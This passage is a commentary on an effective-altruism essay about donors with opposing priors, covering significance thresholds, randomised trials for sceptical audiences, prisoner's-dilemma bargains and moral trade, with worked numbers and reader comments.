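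Self-interest surely makes the StarCraft complaints worse, since a weak faction is a good excuse for losing, but the bias doesn't require it. Davidai and Gilovich found that making excuses couldn't fully explain the asymmetry, and the people who overcounted annoying trials had no faction to defend. Donors have interests at stake too, including their reputations and friendships, and may not want to learn that they gave to the wrong cause for ten years. Agreement among academics is good evidence only if they reached it fairly independently, and the narrator of Part I doubts that labour historians did.

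Other readers thought the author had confused a belief with a gut feeling, which philosophers sometimes call an "alief". Someone standing on a glass floor high above a street may believe it is perfectly safe and still tremble. One commenter described a father who once said alcohol would be illegal if it were invented today, but who offers his child a drink at every visit and was alarmed to hear about cannabis. Another commenter could understand *feeling* that Terran was the weakest, but not believing it after setting out all the evidence against it.

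A bet would help to distinguish a belief from a gut feeling. Someone with only a gut feeling that Terran is weak would refuse to stake much money on it, just as someone afraid on the glass floor would still bet that it will hold. The author claims to be "convinced", which sounds like a belief. If it is only a feeling, the example is much less troubling, because you can donate according to your beliefs even if the feeling persists.

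The same commenter made the harshest criticism of the essay, which was that MathiasKB gives up on a basic skill and implies that nobody can learn it. The commenter was instinctively pro-socialist as a child but changed that opinion after seeing evidence against it. In the commenter's experience, effective altruists often do the same. They start out thinking their favourite political cause is the most effective, look for evidence, don't find enough, and turn to global health or animal welfare instead.

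This is a fair complaint about the author's attitude to StarCraft. Anyone who can explain so clearly why players overrate their own difficulties should be able to become less confident that Terran is weak, even if the feeling never goes away. But people can change their minds without getting closer to the truth. The players who switched factions all changed their minds, and most then made the same mistake about their new faction.

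## Can randomised trials give the two sides common ground?

Part III opens with two thank-you emails. The narrator's donation has helped launch charter cities in two developing countries, which took some dirty political manoeuvring. The Samaritan's donation has paid for a new lobbying branch of the Developing Unions Project. The branch aims to shut down two charter cities because employers there use the lax rules to get around union agreements, and it will have to use dirty tactics too. The narrator works out that the two donations have together achieved nothing, and wants to yell at the Samaritan.

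The two sides look for a way to work together. First they try to write down all their priors and see where they differ, but this proves tedious and intractable, so they decide to do without priors. They will run randomised experiments and accept any result that chance alone would rarely produce, using a cut-off they agree on in advance. The narrator admits that this will occasionally mislead them badly. But both sides can trust the procedure, and it gives them a list of projects they agree are worth funding. They pool their money on those projects, which makes the world slightly better.

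In a footnote, MathiasKB doubts it is a coincidence that "frequentism came to dominate academia". Frequentism is the school of statistics that defines a probability as how often something would happen if you repeated a procedure many times. A Bayesian can be 80% sure that unions help, but a frequentist won't put a number on that, because unions either help or they don't. The frequentist instead asks how often a particular test would give the wrong answer. Answering that doesn't require a prior, so people who disagree about nearly everything can run the same test and get the same answer.

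MathiasKB doesn't endorse this ending, though many readers took it as the moral of the essay. MathiasKB told the curator that the ending "isn't great" and that the point had been how pervasive priors are. In a separate LessWrong comment, MathiasKB defended trials more modestly, saying that evaluating them is good practice because you get feedback, and that the people who do it best also tend to be better at judging claims that are hard to test.

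### What a significance threshold measures

Suppose the two donors test whether free legal advice helps workers recover unpaid wages, and set their threshold at 5%. After the trial, they compare the workers who got advice with those who didn't, and calculate how often chance would produce a difference at least that large if the advice did nothing. The project passes if the answer is below 5%.

This means that a useless project has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that a project that has passed is useless is a different number, and nobody can calculate it without a prior.

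It also depends on the trial's power, which is the chance that a project that really works will pass. With 80% power, a pass is 16 times more likely if the advice works than if it doesn't (80 divided by 5). Someone who began at 50% and someone who began at 5% would then believe:

| Result | Began at 50% | Began at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One fail | 17% | 1% |
| One pass | 94% | 46% |
| Two independent passes | 99.6% | 93% |

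After one pass, the first person is nearly certain that the advice works and the second still thinks it probably doesn't, though neither has made a mistake.

At the same rates, if the donors test 1,000 projects and only 50 of them work, about 40 of those will pass, along with about 48 of the 950 useless ones, so more than half of the projects on their list would be useless. If 500 of the 1,000 work, about 400 of those and 25 useless ones will pass, so only about 6% of the list would be useless. The donors therefore can't judge how far to trust the list without a prior, which is some idea of how promising the candidates were before the tests.

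A stricter significance threshold would help. If the threshold were 0.5% and the trial were large enough to keep the power at 80%, one positive result would raise the person who began at 5% to 89% confidence. But larger trials cost more, and the donors would have to agree on how much the extra certainty is worth.

The rule doesn't get rid of priors, but it can settle what the two fund together. They can agree in advance to pay for whatever passes, and someone who ends up at 46% can keep to the agreement without claiming to be convinced.

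### Randomising for a sceptical audience

There is a good theoretical case for part of the narrator's plan. In *A Theory of Experimenters*, Banerjee, Chassang and colleagues (2020) point out that a Bayesian who only wants to inform their own decision never needs to randomise, because they can choose who gets the treatment in whatever way they expect to learn most from. Randomising becomes valuable when the experimenter also has to satisfy an audience whose members have different priors, such as a drug regulator or the referees of a journal.

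If the narrator chose by hand which towns got a charter-city project and which served as the comparison, the Samaritan could suspect that the chosen towns were about to grow anyway. Any list the narrator drew up might look badly flawed to someone, given their prior, but nobody can make that objection to assigning the towns by coin toss before the toss happens.

Banerjee and colleagues prove that a standard randomised trial offers every such sceptic a guarantee. Suppose the decision is whether to give everyone a treatment, and each person's outcome counts as either a success or a failure. The experimenter randomly assigns half of *N* representative participants to the treatment, then picks whichever option did better. By anyone's prior, the expected success rate will fall short of what a perfectly informed choice would achieve by at most:

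√(1/*N*)

The shortfall is at most 10 percentage points with 100 participants and at most one with 10,000. Roughly random assignment doesn't guarantee this. In a 2004 study, Miguel and Kremer assigned schools to treatment groups in alphabetical order. Critics objected, but a later paper argued that the study's other precautions had made its conclusions valid.

This helps the narrator, with two qualifications. The experimenter simply picks the option that did better, so the guarantee doesn't depend on a significance threshold. The guarantee also concerns what each person should expect *before* the trial, so once the results are in, the Samaritan may think that this particular trial favoured the wrong option. The donors should therefore commit to the rule before they see any results.

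*Decision Theoretic Approaches to Experiment Design and External Validity* (Banerjee, Chassang and Snowberg, 2015) gives the footnote some support. It argues that a non-Bayesian model, in which experimenters guard against the worst case, fits real experimenters best. Randomisation and frequentist decisions follow naturally from this model. But in a later version, Banerjee and colleagues conclude that decisions outside the original setting remain "inherently subjective", even after a large trial. If legal advice works in one country, the Samaritan and the narrator can still disagree about whether it would work in another.

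The donors may also have given up too early on spelling out their priors. They can't list every prior they hold, but they need only a few for a single trial. According to *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026), statisticians have studied how to design an experiment for a second Bayesian with a different prior since at least 1980. Some have considered several Bayesians at once, looking for the design that minimises the weighted average of their risks. The narrator and the Samaritan could each state how likely they think the legal advice is to work, then choose a trial large enough for either result to satisfy them both.

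### The bargain in numbers

The other half of Part III describes a bargain that doesn't depend on trials. It needs only a project that both donors value, for whatever reason.

Suppose each donor makes one gift. Each values a gift to their own project at 10, a gift to the rival's project at minus 10, and a gift to a shared project at 3. (These numbers are invented too.) The narrator's payoff comes first in each cell:

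| | Samaritan funds unions | Samaritan funds the shared project |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrator funds charter cities** | 0, 0 | 13, −7 |
| **Narrator funds the shared project** | −7, 13 | 6, 6 |

Each gets nothing if they oppose each other and 6 if they pool their money. But whatever the Samaritan does, the narrator gains 7 by switching from the shared project to charter cities, and the Samaritan can reason the same way about unions. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are better off if neither defects than if both do. One LessWrong reader recognised it in the story and thought the obvious lesson was to agree not to use underhand tactics.

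The bargain is worth making only if each donor thinks the rival's project does enough harm. With these payoffs, the harm has to be greater than 4. If each donor put it at only 2, opposing each other would give them 8 each, and pooling their money would leave them worse off.

Several readers doubted that the harm is anywhere near that large. One asked whether unions and charter cities depend much on donations, and whether donations often cancel out. This reader could see it happening with campaigns for and against abortion, and suggested that perhaps everyone could agree that advocacy isn't charity. Another said they would be baffled if GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, told them that a donation had gone towards sabotaging a socialist commune, since "that's what the CIA is for". This second reader didn't expect the next commune or the next charter city to flourish, but thought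 both movements would learn something from each attempt.

Scott Alexander had made a similar argument in *Beware Systemic Change*, a blog post from before the 2016 US election. He divides causes into "man versus nature", such as healing the sick, which almost nobody opposes, and "man versus man", such as raising the minimum wage. In a dialogue that takes up much of the post, a character called Bob imagines that effective altruists raise $10 million for the Democrats and another $10 million for the Republicans. The donations cancel out, and $20 million that could have fed the hungry has been spent. Bob wants a general norm against spending money on such fights.

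Alice answers that effective altruists mostly agree about politics, so nearly all their money would go to one side. Bob replies that they might all be on the wrong side, and that if they are wrong about half the time, their efforts will still add up to zero in the long run. When Alice says they would study the evidence first, Bob compares this to picking stocks, where everyone else has studied the evidence too. He adds that many of the cleverest people of the 1920s admired Stalin. He also cites Friedrich Engels, who worked in a Manchester firm he disliked so that he could support Karl Marx, much as some effective altruists take well-paid jobs to give the money away.

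Bob's worry goes beyond the essay's, because a movement whose members agree can put all its money into something disastrous, while two opposed donors at least limit each other's mistakes. Alexander later noted that readers' comments had left him unsure whether he still agreed with this part of the post.

### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes almost the same bargain as Part III. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and her colleague Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. An onlooker points out that the gifts will cancel out and that both like Oxfam. They agree to give Oxfam the $2,000 instead, and each thinks the world is better for it.

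Ord defines moral trade as trade that differences in the parties' moral views make possible. The essay's bargain may not strictly qualify, because the narrator and the Samaritan both want to do the most good but disagree about what works. This makes little practical difference because, as Ord notes, people also trade because they disagree about the facts, which is why the same shares have so many buyers and sellers.

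The two gifts don't have to be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, he could swap $1,000 of it and still send the other $9,000 to the gun-control charity. This answers a worry from one reader of the essay that the smaller camp would gain more if everybody switched to compromise projects. The reader proposed the same solution as Ord, which is for the larger camp to give up only as much as the smaller one.

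The deal can also make sense when both sides are somewhat overconfident. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each think their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Then $1,000 to each side is worth as much to each of them as $500 to their own side alone. They should still trade if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaigners. In the example with charter cities and unions, each donor would value the rival's project at −5 instead of −10. Opposing each other would give each donor 5, so pooling for 6 would still be slightly better.

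Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust, and he distinguishes two kinds. Factual trust is confidence that the other person will do what they promised. Donors could show each other their receipts every year and stop if one of them cheats, which turns a single prisoner's dilemma into a repeated one. With the payoffs above, cheating brings in 13 once and then nothing if the other donor never cooperates again, while keeping the deal brings in 6 every year. Keeping the deal is the better choice if each year has at least a 54% chance of being followed by another. Alternatively, both donors could hand over a deposit that they lose if they cheat. It would have to be worth more than 7 to them, or more than 14 if half of all cheats get away with it.

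Counterfactual trust is confidence that the other person would have acted differently without the deal. It is harder to establish because receipts can't show what the Samaritan would have done. Someone who never meant to give to unions could threaten to, and the narrator might then pay to prevent a donation that was never going to happen.

*Counterfactual Trust*, a blog post about Ord's idea, points out another problem. A compromise charity can use only so much money. If the narrator gives some of it, other donors who would have given it may instead fund something the narrator opposes. The narrator and the Samaritan could both keep their promises and still free up other donors' money for new fights over charter cities.

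People have tried at least once to build a market for such deals. Before the 2012 US presidential election, a website called Repledge planned to match Democratic and Republican donations and send the matched money to charity, but it never carried out a trade. Ord presumed that legal doubts had stopped it, since the Federal Election Commission had split 3–3 on the question. The political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2025) writes instead, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, that the commission eventually approved Repledge but the site ran out of money.

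In a 2024 survey, Pelc also asked Americans to imagine that they had $100 for their party and had met someone with $100 for the other party. About 86% said they would accept such a deal and give the money to a charity they liked instead. When the deal was over abortion, 73% agreed. Pelc then tried to make the offer less attractive by limiting it to Democrats and Republicans, asking in the last days of the presidential campaign, and replacing the charity with public parks. Even so, 83% agreed.

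These figures probably overstate how many real donors would trade. Nobody had to give up any money, and strong partisans, who are the most likely to donate, were less willing (78%) than moderates (88%). Trust was also a problem, as Ord expected. When Pelc asked people in the first survey for their main concern about the party deal, the most common of the listed objections, chosen by 27%, was that they didn't trust the other person to keep it.

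How committed an opponent was made almost no difference to people's willingness to trade. In theory, people should be keener to trade with a more committed opponent, because they gain more by stopping that opponent's donation. Pelc suspects that people's dislike of dealing with a strong opponent cancelled out this incentive.

### What trials leave out

Even if both sides keep the deal, the money may go to the wrong things. Trials suit projects that directly affect many separate people or places, such as legal advice. It is much harder to run a trial of a country's constitution, or of an institution that depends on people choosing to join. One EA Forum reader complained that trials are expensive and favour the status quo, and recommended cheaper methods such as cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time without assigning them to anything. These methods would cover more questions,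 but the donors would again argue about what caused the results.

Another EA Forum commenter thought both sides would agree that a country's political and economic development matters far more than anything they could test in a trial. If so, it isn't obvious that they should retreat to smaller questions just because those are easier to agree on. The commenter made the same point about supporters of faster and slower AI development.

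This objection is stronger against the trials than against the bargain. The shared project need not come from a trial, and the two sides could back political reforms they both want, such as less corruption. If a gift to such a reform were worth 5 to each donor instead of 3, pooling would give them 10 each instead of 6. But they would need to check that they wanted the same reform. The narrator and the Samaritan could both support "better enforcement of contracts" and then disagree about whether unions or courts should do the enforcing.

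A LessWrong reader suggested that the two work in different countries, with unions in one and a charter city in the other, and see which does better. If the minus 10 comes mainly from the projects sabotaging each other, as in the emails, working apart would prevent most of the harm. But if the narrator thinks that unions make workers poorer, he would expect that harm in any country. The comparison wouldn't settle much either, since the countries would differ in many other ways and the losing side could blame any of them.

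Another suggestion, from the EA Forum, was for both sides to forecast what will happen in various countries and see who does better. Forecasts can cover elections, growth and wages across whole countries, which trials mostly can't. They also make it harder to explain away a failure, because the narrator would have to say in advance how likely a new charter city is to survive its first change of government. Collecting enough results could take many years, and a good forecaster can be right about growth but wrong about what caused it. But the donors would only have to agree in advance on the questions and how to score the answers.
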